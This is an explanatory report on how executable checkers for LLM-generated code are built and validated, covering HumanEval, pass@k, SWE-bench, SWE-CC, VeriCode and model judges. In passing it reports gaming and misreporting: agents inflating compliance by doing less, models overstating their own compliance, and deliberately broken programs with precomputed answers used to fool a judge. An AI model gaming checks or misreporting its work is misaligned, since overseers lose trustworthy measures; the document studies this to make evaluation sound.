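# Executable checkers for constraints on code written by language models: how they are built, how they are validated, and how tests leak or mislabel results

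## What an executable checker is and what a pass means

An executable checker is a program that decides whether code written by a language model meets a constraint, such as "return the list sorted" or "use no external library". It takes the code, or sometimes a record of how the model produced it, and returns a verdict without human judgment. Benchmarks for coding models, such as HumanEval and SWE-bench, are collections of programming tasks with checkers, and a model's score is the share of its answers that the checkers accept.

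The most familiar checker is the unit test, a few lines of code that run one small piece of a program on a chosen input and compare the result with the expected one. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns a list of numbers in ascending order. A test in Python could look like this:

```python
def check(candidate):
    assert candidate([3, 1, 2]) == [1, 2, 3]
    assert candidate([5, 5, 1]) == [1, 5, 5]
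    assert candidate([]) == []
```

`candidate` stands for the function the model wrote. An `assert` line does nothing if the comparison holds and raises an error if it doesn't, so `check` runs to its end only if all three comparisons hold. The second line catches a function that removes duplicates while sorting, which would pass the other two lines but return `[1, 5]` on this one.

### HumanEval

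Before 2021, researchers mostly graded generated code by how closely its text matched a reference solution, the answer that a benchmark's authors treat as correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, argued against this because a vast number of different programs can do the same thing. When they scored samples from Codex, OpenAI's early coding model, with a standard text-similarity measure, wrong programs often scored higher than correct ones. They proposed running the code instead and released the HumanEval benchmark for this purpose.

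HumanEval has 164 Python problems, written by hand because Codex had trained on a large part of GitHub, which already contained solutions to many public problems. Each problem has a function signature (the function's name and inputs), a docstring (a description in English, often with examples), a reference solution and, on average, 7.7 unit tests. The model receives the signature and docstring and writes the function body.

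The first problem, reproduced in the documentation of the evaluation toolkit EvalScope, is to write a function named `has_close_elements`. It takes a list of numbers and a threshold, and returns whether any two of the numbers are closer together than the threshold. The docstring gives two examples, one of which is that `[1.0, 2.0, 3.0]` with threshold 0.5 yields `False`. These are stated tests, since the model can read them. The hidden tests, which the model does not see, are in a `check` function like the one above. They begin with a new list, `[1.0, 2.0, 3.9, 4.0, 5.0, 2.2]`, which must yield `True` at 0.3 and `False` at 0.05. A function that compared only neighbouring numbers would satisfy both docstring examples and both of these assertions. To expose the mistake, the remaining assertions must include a list like `[1.0, 5.0, 1.1]`, where the two close numbers are not adjacent.

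To grade an answer, the harness joins the model's code to the hidden tests and runs the result as one program under a time limit. OpenAI's public code for doing this, *human eval*, records each result as "passed", "timed out" or "failed". In a version adapted by the model-hosting company Hugging Face, any error counts as a failure, whether it comes from a wrong answer, a typo or a missing library, and a function that satisfies six out of seven assertions gets no credit. OpenAI warns that some correct programs may also fail if the computer is short of memory.

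The time limit keeps an endless loop from stalling the evaluation, but it also makes speed a constraint, and how much that matters depends on the tasks. Chen and colleagues also ran Codex on APPS, a set of contest-style problems, with a limit of three seconds. Codex solved 3.70% of the interview-level problems within the limit when given 1,000 attempts at each, and 7.94% if timeouts don't count as failures.

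The checker should run the model's code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it cannot damage the host machine or reach the network, because nobody has vetted the code. OpenAI ships its harness with the line that executes the model's code disabled, so that users have to read the warning before they enable it.

HumanEval is now mostly of historical interest. Klu's *humaneval benchmark*, a vendor's glossary entry, describes it as saturated for frontier models as of October 2026. Its tests were also too sparse to catch all wrong code. A successor, HumanEval+, kept the format and scoring formula but added tests. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) puts the count at about 764 per problem.

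### pass@k

A language model usually writes a different program each time it gets the same prompt, so a single attempt is a noisy measure. The usual score is pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests. Chen and colleagues estimate it by drawing n samples per problem, with n at least as large as k, counting the c samples that pass, and computing

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

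The denominator is the number of ways to pick k samples out of n, and the numerator is the number of those picks in which every sample fails. One minus the ratio is the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen samples passes. The symbol in front denotes the average over the problems.

If a problem has n = 10 samples and c = 3 of them pass, the formula for k = 1 gives 1 − 7/10 = 0.3, the share that passed. For k = 5, there are 252 ways to pick five of the ten samples, and 21 of those contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92.

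Treating 0.3 as the true chance of success gives 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵, or 0.83, but Chen and colleagues show that this method is biased. Its estimates are too low on average because the 0.3 is itself estimated from ten samples. The failure term (1 − p)ᵏ is convex in p, so the effects of overestimating and underestimating p don't cancel out.

A pass@k figure for a high k assumes that someone can pick out a correct sample. Codex-S, a further-trained Codex, solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one sample and 77.5% when the tests were used to choose among 100. Choosing the sample to which the model gave the highest average log-probability instead solved 44.5%. The count c also includes any wrong programs that pass the tests. If all three passing samples in the example above were wrong, pass@5 would still be 0.92.

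### How SWE-bench grades a patch

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extended the same approach from single functions to whole projects, with 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python repositories. Each task starts from a GitHub issue (a bug report or feature request) that a developer later resolved with a pull request, a proposed set of changes. The model gets the issue text and the code from before the fix, and has to write a patch. The hidden tests come from the same pull request as the reference solution, called the "gold patch".

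To decide which tests count, the researchers ran the pull request's test files twice, once without the gold patch and once with it. Tests that went from failing to passing form a list called FAIL_TO_PASS. Tests that passed both times form PASS_TO_PASS, which detects fixes that break something else. A model's patch resolves the task only if every test on both lists passes. A test missing from the results counts as a failure. A patch that won't apply, even after an automatic attempt to repair its formatting, scores zero.

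So under the official protocol, a patch that fixes the bug but breaks one old feature scores the same as no patch at all, as *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) points out. The median task has 51 tests for old behaviour and only one for the fix, so the evidence that a model solved the actual problem often comes from a single test.

SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of SWE-bench, became the standard benchmark after 2024. OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the subset, citing tests that reject correct patches and models that had seen the answers in training.

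### The oracle problem

In software testing, a test oracle is whatever decides whether an output is right. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define the oracle problem as the challenge of telling a program's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour for a given input. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, illustrate it with a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. The function correctly returns `False` for 1900, because century years are leap years only when they are divisible by 400, but a test can't confirm this without a source for the right answer. Working out the right answers in advance is easy for leap years but takes a lot of work for most real programs.

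Mughal and Bilal advise asking what one would cite to defend a checker's verdict. For HumanEval, that is a docstring and its author's reading of it, and for SWE-bench, it is tests that developers wrote alongside their own fix. If the author or developers misread the requirement, the checker will accept code that shares the misreading and reject code that doesn't.

Even with a perfect oracle, a test can miss errors on inputs it doesn't try. "Return the list sorted" applies to every possible list, but the test at the start of this section tries only three. Similarly, a leap-year function that only checks whether 4 divides the year is right about 2000, 2023 and 2024 but wrong about 1900. The calendar repeats every 400 years, and the function is wrong about three years in each cycle, so testing ten random years would expose the error about 7% of the time, and testing a hundred would expose it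 about 53% of the time. A tester who thinks of century years could expose it by testing 1900 alone.

The best-known statement of this limit is the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes that Dijkstra knew the exception, which is that a function with finitely many possible inputs can be tested on all of them. In other cases, a pass is only evidence that the program is correct, and this evidence is stronger the more likely a wrong program would have been to fail.

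Even on the inputs it tries, a test checks only part of the program's behavior. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* relays an example from the software tester Doug Hoffman, in which a program takes ten hours to add 2 and 2 and get 4.

Regehr (2026), in *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles*, calls the test case the simplest kind of checker and a weak one. His example is a C compiler written by Anthropic's model Claude. The compiler passed a notoriously harsh test suite but still had 34 bugs that made it translate programs incorrectly.

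A property-based test generates many inputs and checks a general rule on each. For a sorting function, the rule might be that the output is in order and has the same elements as the input. Nobody has to work out the expected output for each input, but the test still covers only a sample of the possible inputs. A static check inspects the code without running it. This suits a constraint such as "use no external library", but it doesn't show whether the function sorts.

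A formal proof covers every input, relative to a written specification. *VeriContest* (2026), for example, pairs each of its contest problems with a machine-checked proof that the reference code satisfies the specification. That moves the question to whether the specification is right. *VerusEval* (2026) examined specifications that language models had written, and could prove fewer than half of those that the verifier accepted equivalent to the reference version. (Some of the rest may be fine, since a failed proof attempt doesn't establish a difference.)

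A language model used as a judge reads the code or its output and assesses whether they meet a constraint. It can check constraints that no ordinary program measures, such as whether the names in the code are clear, but its verdict may be based only on what the model learned in training.

### False passes and false rejections

Any checker can be wrong in two ways, by accepting wrong code (a false pass) or by rejecting correct code (a false rejection).

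| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Code is correct** | true positive | false rejection (false negative) |
| **Code is wrong** | false pass (false positive) | true negative |

Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if it never gives a false pass, which means accepting incorrect code, and complete if it never gives a false rejection, which means rejecting correct code. They add that in general no oracle is both. Some of the testing literature treats a failing test as the positive result. In *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025), a "true positive" is a test that fails when it should, so a "false positive" would be a test that fails when it shouldn't. This report uses "false pass" and "false rejection" to avoid that ambiguity.

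Two rates describe how often a checker gets it right, and *AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark built on programming competitions, uses both in place of the older habit of counting tests:

$$\text{true positive rate} = \frac{\text{correct solutions accepted}}{\text{all correct solutions}} \qquad \text{true negative rate} = \frac{\text{wrong solutions rejected}}{\text{all wrong solutions}}$$

Neither the true positive rate nor the true negative rate is useful alone, because a checker that accepts every solution has a perfect true positive rate. Measuring both requires solutions already known to be correct or incorrect. *CodeContests+* (2025) took 100 correct and 100 incorrect past submissions for each of its contest problems and ran its tests on them.

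The probability that a passing program is correct depends on how often the model writes correct code, as well as on the checker's two rates. Suppose a checker has a true positive rate of 0.95 and a true negative rate of 0.80, and a weak model writes correct code 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 answers, 95 correct ones and 180 wrong ones pass. The model scores 27.5%, but only about a third of its passing programs are correct. With a strong model that is right 90% of the time, 855 correct answers and 20 wrong ones pass. It scores 87.5%, slightly below its true rate, and about 98% of its passing programs are correct. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) reports this share of accepted programs that are correct as precision. The comparison assumes that the checker catches both models' mistakes equally often. The strong model's mistakes are likely to be subtler, so the 98% is probably too high.

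## Turning a written constraint into a checker

Whoever writes a checker must first decide what evidence would show that code meets the constraint. Most constraints depend on one of four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Example constraint | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs on given inputs | "return the list sorted" | runs the code and compares the results |
| Structure of the source | "use no external library" | parses the code and inspects it without running it |
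| Running time or memory | "run in n log n time" | runs the code on inputs of growing size and measures |
| Record of an agent's work | "run the test suite before committing" | reads the log of commands |

An agent is a model that runs commands and edits files over many steps. If a constraint requires an agent to run the tests before committing, the checker has to read the agent's log, because two agents can submit identical patches even though only one of them ran the tests first.

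To check structure, a program parses the code into a syntax tree, which records how its parts nest (for example, a call inside a loop inside a function). For "use no external library", the checker lists every import statement in the tree and compares the list with Python's standard library. A plain text search for `import numpy` would miss `from numpy import array` and wrongly flag a comment that contains the phrase. The tree check can also miss a library, because Python code can load one while it runs by passing its name to the function `__import__`.

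A checker usually can't replace one kind of evidence with another. In *SWE-IF*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give the example of a prompt that asks for a Fibonacci function written with a `for` loop. A recursive function that returns the same numbers passes every output test but violates the constraint.

Some constraints, such as "the code should be readable" or "idiomatic", are hard to turn into a checker. Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, identify these by writing down the condition for failing. If that takes a word like "reasonably" or "appropriate", the constraint isn't yet precise enough to check. Human reviewers apply such constraints without much difficulty, but they rely on standards that the document doesn't state.

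A checker for readability usually tests something measurable that tends to go with it, such as whether each function stays within a limit on branches. This changes the constraint, because a programmer could split a tangled function into ten small ones named `a` to `j` and meet the limit without making the code easier to read.

### Three hard cases

The obvious checkers for "do not modify the input", "use recursion" and "run in n log n time" all reject some valid code and accept some violations.

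Suppose the task is to return a sorted list without modifying the input. A naive checker might search the code for methods that change a list in place, such as `.sort()`.

```python
def valid(xs):
    ys = list(xs)          # makes a copy
    ys.sort()
    return ys

def violation(xs):
    xs[:] = sorted(xs)     # overwrites the caller's list
    return xs
```

The checker rejects `valid`, which sorts only its own copy, and accepts `violation`, which never calls `.sort()`. It's better to run the function and compare the input before and after. Writing `before = xs` only gives the same list a second name, so the comparison would always succeed. The checker needs a deep copy, which also duplicates any lists inside the list. It also needs an unsorted input, because `violation` leaves `[1, 2, 3]` in the same order. If the list holds objects that don't define equality, the copy will still differ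 from the original, and the checker will reject every solution.

The obvious checker for "use recursion" searches the syntax tree for a function that calls itself by name. For example, if the task asks for a function with a given name that adds up a list, the checker inspects that function.

```python
def valid(xs):
    def add_from(i):
        return 0 if i == len(xs) else xs[i] + add_from(i + 1)
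    return add_from(0)

def violation(xs):
    if len(xs) < 0:        # never true
        return violation(xs)
    return sum(xs)
```

`valid` never calls itself, because its inner helper does the recursion. `violation` contains a call to itself that can never run. A better static check would follow calls between all the functions and look for a cycle, which would also catch two functions that call each other. To avoid counting calls that never run, the checker can run the program and record how deeply the calls nest. On a list of ten numbers, `add_from` nests eleven deep, while `violation` never calls itself.

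Some cases remain that no technique can settle. For example, a function might call itself once to make a negative argument positive, then compute the result in a loop. The constraint "use recursion" doesn't specify whether this counts, so whoever wrote the constraint has to decide.

"Run in n log n time" means the number of steps may grow only slightly faster than the input length n. A naive checker might reject all nested loops, since they often take n² steps.

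```python
from heapq import merge

def valid(xs):
    runs = [[x] for x in xs]
    while len(runs) > 1:
        merged = []
        for i in range(0, len(runs), 2):
            merged.append(list(merge(*runs[i:i + 2])))
        runs = merged
    return runs[0] if runs else []

def violation(xs):
    rest, out = list(xs), []
    while rest:
        out.append(min(rest))
        rest.remove(out[-1])
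    return out
```

In `valid`, each round of the outer loop merges neighbouring lists, halving their number. There are about log₂ n rounds, and each handles n elements. `violation` has only one visible loop, but `min` and `remove` each scan the remaining list on every pass, which adds up to about n² steps.

The alternative is to measure running time. When the input grows from one million elements to two million, the time should rise by a factor of about 2.1 for n log n and 4 for n². That gap is wide enough to catch `violation`, but a method that takes n(log n)² steps would rise by a factor of 2.2, and ordinary timing noise can hide the difference between 2.1 and 2.2. The choice of inputs also matters, because quicksort that always splits the list around its first element is fast on shuffled lists and quadratic on sorted ones.

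A checker that counts comparisons instead of seconds avoids timing noise, but it also passes an insertion sort that uses binary search to find each position. That sort makes only about n log n comparisons, while the number of elements it shifts grows with n². As with unit tests, passing is evidence but not proof that the code meets the constraint, since no set of measurements covers every n.

### From project documents to 823 checkers

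In the hard cases above, a person considered one constraint at a time. Dang and colleagues tried to do the same for many constraints in SWE-CC, a benchmark from October 2026 that measures whether coding agents follow the written rules of the projects they contribute to. They took the 12 Python projects behind SWE-bench Verified and had an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 do most of the reading and drafting.

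The agent first collected the documents that contributors must follow, including developer documentation, pull-request templates, and files such as `AGENTS.md`, which hold instructions for coding agents. It read the templates as raw text because they often put instructions in comments that a browser doesn't show, and a rule read without its comment can seem to mean its opposite. One of the paper's authors checked the list of pages before the agent continued.

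Next, the agent split the documents into 1,759 atomic policies, each with one condition and one required behaviour. It stored each policy with the original sentence, that sentence's location, and any nearby text that granted an exception.

Filtering then removed more than half of the policies. The first 770 were removed because an agent's run could not show whether it had followed them, or because scoring them would count the same thing twice. Some concerned events that don't occur in the test setting, such as a discussion with reviewers. Others were subjective or depended on facts outside the run, such as whether the patch was the contributor's first. Of the remaining 989, another 166 were removed because they were recommendations rather than requirements, which left 823.

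Telling requirements from recommendations meant reading the surrounding text as well as looking for the word "must". Django and SymPy have nearly identical limits on the length of a commit's summary line, but only SymPy's counts as mandatory, because the text around Django's permits exceptions.

Finally, Claude turned each policy into a checker with two parts. The precondition picks out the things the policy applies to, such as every commit the agent made, and the post-condition judges each of them. SymPy's documentation says "Keep the first line 71 characters or less", which becomes, in simplified form:

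```python
def precondition(run):
    return run.commit_messages

def postcondition(message):
    return len(message.split("\n")[0]) <= 71

def check(run):
    targets = precondition(run)
    if not targets:
        return "not applicable"
    ok = all(postcondition(t) for t in targets)
    return "satisfied" if ok else "violated"
```

In the paper's example, a 41-character commit summary satisfies the 71-character limit and a 93-character one violates it. Those two cases wouldn't expose a checker that used `<` instead of `<=` and so rejected a summary of exactly 71 characters. The mistake is easy to make, and a diagram in the paper labels the policy "commit summary < 71 characters" although the text states it correctly.

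The "not applicable" result prevents an agent from getting credit for rules it never had occasion to break. To do this, the precondition has to select the situation the rule is about. For example, the rule "do not force-push" forbids overwriting a project's shared history. Its precondition should select every push, and its post-condition should check that none of them used the force option. If the precondition selected only forced pushes, the checker could report violations but never compliance.

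A fourth outcome, "undetermined", is for policies that apply but can't be decided from the stored run. One such policy requires that a new test fail on the code from before the fix. Checking this requires the result of running the test on that code, which the record may not include.

Each checker also needs a rule for which code it grades. An agent that edits one line of a badly formatted file isn't responsible for the formatting of the other lines, so formatting checks cover only the changed lines. But a check that a function matches its description covers the whole function once the agent has edited any of it.

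Only 294 of the 823 checkers decide their policy exactly, as the character count does. The other 529 look for a visible sign that the policy was followed. Django requires commit summaries in the past tense, and its checker accepts a leading verb that ends in "-ed" or appears on a list of 118 irregular forms. The rule as printed would also accept "Embed fonts in the output.", which is not in the past tense, and would reject "Doc'd", which is missing from the list. Such errors were rare in 3,661 commits by the agents, where the checker and a reader agreed on tense 99.6% of the time.

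The researchers also ran the checkers on small invented cases and had two people audit a sample.

### How often agents follow the rules

Dang and colleagues then gave agents the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, but asked for a complete contribution, with a commit, a pull-request description and any necessary tests and documentation. They tried four models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5) in two scaffolds, programs that connect a model to a command line. The prompt linked to the project's guidelines and told the agent to read them before starting.

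The agents fixed the bug in 74.6% to 94.4% of runs, depending on the model and scaffold, but on average they violated 43.1% of the applicable policies. In the successful runs, about half of the violations were in the record of the agent's work, so a checker given only the final patch would have missed them.

The main reason seems to be that most agents never read the rules. Only 28.9% of runs tried to fetch the guidelines, and 12.6% retrieved any policy text. So the 43.1% mostly measures how well the models' habits happen to fit each project. When the researchers put the policies in a local file, agents opened it in 91.6% of runs. The violation rate fell, but agents still broke about 34% of the applicable rules. The share of bugs they fixed barely changed.

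The average also depends heavily on policies about AI-assisted contributions, such as requirements that contributors disclose the tools they used. Compliance with these policies was only 15% to 21% when agents had to find the rules themselves, compared with 84% for language and framework style. Some of the AI policies require a human to certify having read and understood the change, which an agent working alone can't truthfully do. Leaving out the whole AI category would lower the overall violation rate from 43% to about 33%, going by the paper's figures for each category. That adjustment is too generous to the agents, since they could have met the disclosure rules.

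Excluding the approximate checkers and using only the 294 exact ones changes no model's compliance rate by more than 4.7 percentage points, although it reorders some of the models.

An agent can also get a higher compliance rate by doing less. In one of the researchers' examples, a one-line commit with no description triggers six policies and passes all of them, while a fuller submission triggers 24 and passes 23. So the researchers report how many policies a run triggered as well as how many it followed. Across all the runs, 304 of the 823 policies never applied, mostly because the tasks are bug fixes and many policies concern other kinds of work.

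### VeriCode: choosing constraints that are easy to verify

SWE-CC starts from a project's rules and keeps those that a program can check. Zhong and colleagues, who first published their work as *Vibe Checker*, started from existing checkers instead. Their set of constraints, VeriCode, draws on the more than 800 rules in Ruff, a widely used linter. A linter is a program that inspects source code for style problems and likely mistakes.

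The researchers merged overlapping rules, keeping the broader ones, and dropped rules that apply only in niche situations. They also added some instructions about documentation outside the code, which a linter can't check. They then removed an instruction as too easy if Gemini 2.5 Flash followed it more than 90% of the time on a set of hard problems and adding it didn't lower the share of problems solved. Experts on the team reviewed the remaining instructions.

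VeriCode pairs each of its 30 instructions with a deterministic verifier that returns pass or fail. The verifier uses a Ruff rule if a suitable one exists, and otherwise inspects the syntax tree or matches text patterns. Many instructions have adjustable parameters, so one instruction can yield several levels of difficulty. For example, "Ensure each function has at most {max_branches} branches" has a recommended limit of two to four.

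Zhong and colleagues built the SWE-IF benchmark by attaching five of these instructions to each problem from two existing coding benchmarks. They used a language model to pick instructions that were relevant to the problem and didn't contradict each other. With all five in a single prompt, the best of 31 models from 2025 satisfied every instruction on 46.75% of the practical programming tasks and 40.95% of the contest problems. The models also solved about 6% fewer problems on average than without the instructions. Because of the difficulty filter, the scores probably understate how often the models followed ordinary instructions.

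Passing a linter rule would be of limited interest if nobody cared about the result, so the researchers compared their scores with human preferences. They used ratings from LMArena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, which had more than 800,000 votes on coding questions. For each model they computed

$$\alpha \cdot \text{instruction following} + (1 - \alpha) \cdot \text{functional correctness}$$

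and looked for the weight α at which this score correlated best with the ratings. On the practical tasks the best weight was 0.4 by one measure of correlation (Pearson, which compares values) and 0.7 by another (Spearman, which compares rankings). Taken alone, instruction following tracked the rankings better than correctness on practical tasks, and worse on contest problems.

This is decent evidence that instruction-following scores contain information that test results lack. But a blend of the two scores, weighted to fit the ratings, can't correlate with those ratings worse than either score alone, so the blend's higher correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. The comparison is also between whole models, since the voters didn't judge the benchmark's answers, and models that follow linter rules well may be better in other ways that voters notice.

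### Strict and lenient checkers

Whoever turns an ambiguous sentence into code has to choose which way to err. Two projects from 2026 made opposite choices.

Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, compiles the instruction files that developers write for agents into checks that run while the agent works. One difficulty is that the meaning of an instruction can depend on the headings above it. "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" applies only to backend tests, so ContextCov keeps the headings with each instruction and has a language model rewrite it as a standalone rule. The system then generates one of several kinds of check:

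- For rules about commands, it places a small wrapper in front of the real program. If the file forbids `npm run compile`, the wrapper blocks the command before it runs and tells the agent which rule it broke.
- For rules about source code, it searches the syntax tree.
- For rules about architecture, such as "the UI layer must not import from the database layer", it builds a graph of which files import which and looks for forbidden links.
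- For design principles that need an understanding of intent, it asks a language model, whose verdict produces only a warning.

Sharma's ContextCov interprets ambiguous rules strictly. Given "Use pnpm" (a tool for installing JavaScript packages), it blocks three rival tools everywhere in the project, even if the developer had only one folder in mind. Sharma argues that a developer can override a false alarm or reword the instruction, while a missed violation stays in the code unnoticed. This strictness leads to more false rejections. People who reviewed a sample of 384 flagged violations, without seeing the checks' reasoning, judged about 83% to be real.

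On 300 SWE-bench tasks, 88.3% of the final patches from agents using ContextCov had no violations. The rate was 67.0% for agents that had only the instruction file and 50.3% for agents that got feedback from a second language model. However, ContextCov's own checks scored the patches, and agents in the ContextCov group had up to five rounds to fix whatever those checks reported. The result shows that agents can satisfy a check once they see its error message, but it does not show that they follow the developer's intent.

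Two less circular measures gave mixed results. The agents with ContextCov fixed more bugs (57.3% against 53.0%), so the strictness didn't hurt their bug fixing. But the second language model, reviewing the final patches, found no fault in about the same share from each group (30.1% with ContextCov and 29.2% with only the file). It may have judged the patches on other criteria.

Dhuri (2026) designed the checkers in *Specification Before Generation* to avoid false alarms, even at the risk of missing defects. The study tested whether a fixed 267-word preamble of requirements improves code for payments, healthcare and insurance. Each of the nine syntax-tree checkers looks for one kind of defect, such as storing money as a binary floating-point number, building a database query from raw strings, or handling a payment request so that a retry charges the customer twice.

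Dhuri designed these checkers to favor precision over recall. Precision here is the share of flagged defects that are real, and recall is the share of real defects that the checker flags. (For HARDTESTGEN, precision was about accepted programs instead.) A syntax tree shows that `price * 1.07` uses a floating-point number, but it doesn't show whether `price * rate` does when `rate` comes from another file. A checker that favors precision flags only the first expression.

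Dhuri audited a random sample of 18 findings and judged all of them to be real defects. That fits the design, but the sample is small. If only 85% of the checkers' findings were correct, about one in twenty such audits would still find 18 out of 18 correct. The audit also wasn't independent, because Dhuri wrote the checkers.

Across five models and 50 tasks, the checkers found 148 defects without the preamble and 23 with it. Both counts are too low because the checkers miss some defects, and code with no findings may still be unsafe or fail to work at all. The missed defects matter less when comparing the groups, provided that the checkers miss a similar share in each. The preamble could make those shares differ by steering a model from the obvious form of a defect to one that the checkers don't detect. This probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because Bandit, a security scanner whose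 developers had no connection to the study, found a similar one, from 53 issues of at least medium severity to 11.

The better choice depends on how the verdict is used. Some false alarms are acceptable in a tool that warns developers, if they are easy to dismiss. When a score is published or used to train a model, nobody looks at the individual verdicts, so a false rejection that penalises correct work goes unnoticed.

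### When a model has to judge

Some benchmarks use a language model as the judge. In *CIFE*, Gunnu, Guttula and Patel (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to judge both whether code meets each constraint and whether it is correct. Their benchmark has 1,000 Python tasks with about seven constraints each. They argue that tests with prepared inputs and outputs don't scale to open-ended tasks, some of which can't be executed at all.

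A model judge can cover constraints that a program can't fully check. One CIFE constraint is "Comment each function explaining its purpose and logic clearly". A program can confirm that the comments exist, but judging whether they explain anything takes a reader. A judge may even do better than a program on some constraints that look mechanical. CIFE includes "The time complexity of your solution should be O(n log n)", and a capable model could notice, without measuring anything, that `min` inside a loop makes the `violation` function above quadratic.

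On the constraints, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with human annotators at a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two humans agreed with each other at 0.84. The judge's agreement is good on average, but GPT-4o-mini is a small model by current standards, and it drafted many of the constraints it judged. It also never runs the code, so it only predicts whether the program would work correctly.

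*MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks some constraints with scripts and others with judge agents. The benchmark puts agents through software projects of about seven rounds of instructions, with an average of 13 constraints per round. People assigned each constraint to a script or a judge agent. Scripts check things like required keywords and exact counts. Judge agents, which can explore the project and run commands before deciding, check programming style and whether the tested agent carried out its steps in the right order.

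On 400 sampled constraints, the scripts agreed with human verdicts 92.1% of the time and the judge agents 92.4%. The scripts did no better even though they had the more objective constraints. A language model wrote them, and if it misread a constraint, the deterministic script gives the same wrong answer every time. Judge agents agreed with humans less often, 85.5% of the time, on whether the finished software worked, but the two human annotators initially agreed with each other on only 85% of those items.

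An error rate of this size matters a great deal when a score requires every constraint to hold. The best model, GLM-5.2, met 80.4% of individual constraints but satisfied all of them in only 12.7% of rounds. If a checker wrongly rejected 5% of satisfied constraints, with independent errors, a round that truly met all 13 would pass only about half the time (0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51). Wrong acceptances raise the score instead, so the true figure could be higher or lower than 12.7%.

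Judges also need more computation and are harder to audit. A judge agent may need many steps for each item, while SWE-CC's checkers grade a whole run in about a fifth of a second or less. Wen and colleagues warn that a judge may favour longer answers or answers from its own model family. Dang and colleagues decided against a judge for SWE-CC because it could score the same run differently the second time, and because the measure of one model's behaviour would depend on another model's output. Asking the model that wrote the code whether it complied is also unreliable. Tang (2026), in *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, found that models consistently reported better compliance than a pattern-matching scorer found in their code.

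A single constraint can often be divided between the two methods. For "comment each function clearly", a syntax-tree check can first reject any function without a comment, and the judge then decides only whether the existing comments are clear.

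## Testing the checker before trusting it

A checker is a program, so it can have bugs. Many of these bugs show up when the checker is run on solutions whose correct verdict is already known. The six checks below don't require a person to label a model's answers, because whoever writes a test case deliberately makes it right or wrong.

| Check | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Run the reference solution | a checker that rejects the expected answer | a checker that accepts everything, or accepts only that answer |
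| Run known-bad examples | a condition that is missing or never fires | mistakes that nobody wrote an example of |
| Run several different valid solutions | requirements that nobody stated | unstated requirements that all the chosen solutions happen to meet |
| Repeat the runs | verdicts that depend on chance, timing or leftover files | a checker that is wrong every time |
| Try trivial baselines | a set of cases too thin to expose a useless checker | gaps that only a subtler fault would reveal |
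| Mutation testing | small faults that no test would notice | a reference solution that is itself wrong |

Suppose the task is to return a list of the distinct words in a text, in lower case. The task doesn't specify an order.

```python
def distinct_words(text):              # reference solution
    return sorted(set(text.lower().split()))

def check(candidate):
    assert candidate("the cat the dog") == ["cat", "dog", "the"]
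```

The reference solution passes the checker, so the expected list at least has no typo. SWE-bench runs this check during construction and counts a test only if it passes with the gold patch. DevIntent, a benchmark for constraints that the prompt leaves out, also runs its reference solution.

The expression `list(dict.fromkeys(text.lower().split()))` also does what the task asks, but it keeps the words in order of first appearance, so `check` rejects it. The assertion wrongly requires the alphabetical order copied from the reference solution. Running a second valid solution through `check` reveals the mistake, and comparing `sorted(candidate(...))` with the expected list fixes it.

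Running the checker several times can reveal the same mistake. Python orders a set of strings differently each time it starts, so a solution that returns `list(set(text.lower().split()))` passes the original checker on some runs and fails on others.

Running an obviously useless checker as a trivial baseline tests whether the cases can expose a bad checker. If the only case is the reference solution, a checker that accepts everything gets a perfect result. Adding a wrong solution exposes that checker, but one that accepts only the exact text of the reference still gets both cases right, so the set also needs a second valid solution. Any valid solution exposes a checker that always rejects.

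### Known-good and known-bad examples

A known-bad example is most useful if it breaks one constraint and meets all the others, because a wrong acceptance then shows which condition the checker got wrong. Chen, Babikian and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Satisfiability Checking of String Requirements by Consistent Data and Checker Generation*, had language models write Python checkers for requirements on text, and tested the checkers on strings with known labels. In one example, an email address must have exactly one @, must not end with a full stop, and must have a full stop somewhere after the @. The string `ab@cd.com` meets all three requirements, while `ab@@cd.com`, `ab@cd.` and `ab@cdcom` each break a different one. The best of the Python checkers classified every labelled string correctly, but most constraints on code are less precise than these text requirements.

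Dhuri ran each of the nine defect checkers described earlier on eleven known-bad snippets, which it had to flag, and eleven known-good ones, which it had to leave alone. Each of the 50 tasks also had a weak solution, which had to trigger the checkers chosen for that task, and a strong one, which had to pass all nine. Two checkers missed defects during development, and Dhuri kept the cases they missed as permanent tests. SWE-CC has three invented cases per checker.

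Like Dhuri's audit of 18 findings, this test is small and not independent. A kind of defect Dhuri didn't think of would be missing from both the checkers and the snippets.

Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, ran a set of hidden tests on sixteen deliberately broken programs before using the tests to study how generated code can fool a language-model judge. The programs were written for four small Python tasks and had faults such as precomputed answers, suppressed errors and boundary mistakes. The tests caught fifteen of them. They missed a program that sorted the caller's list in place, because the only test for that fault used a list that was already sorted.

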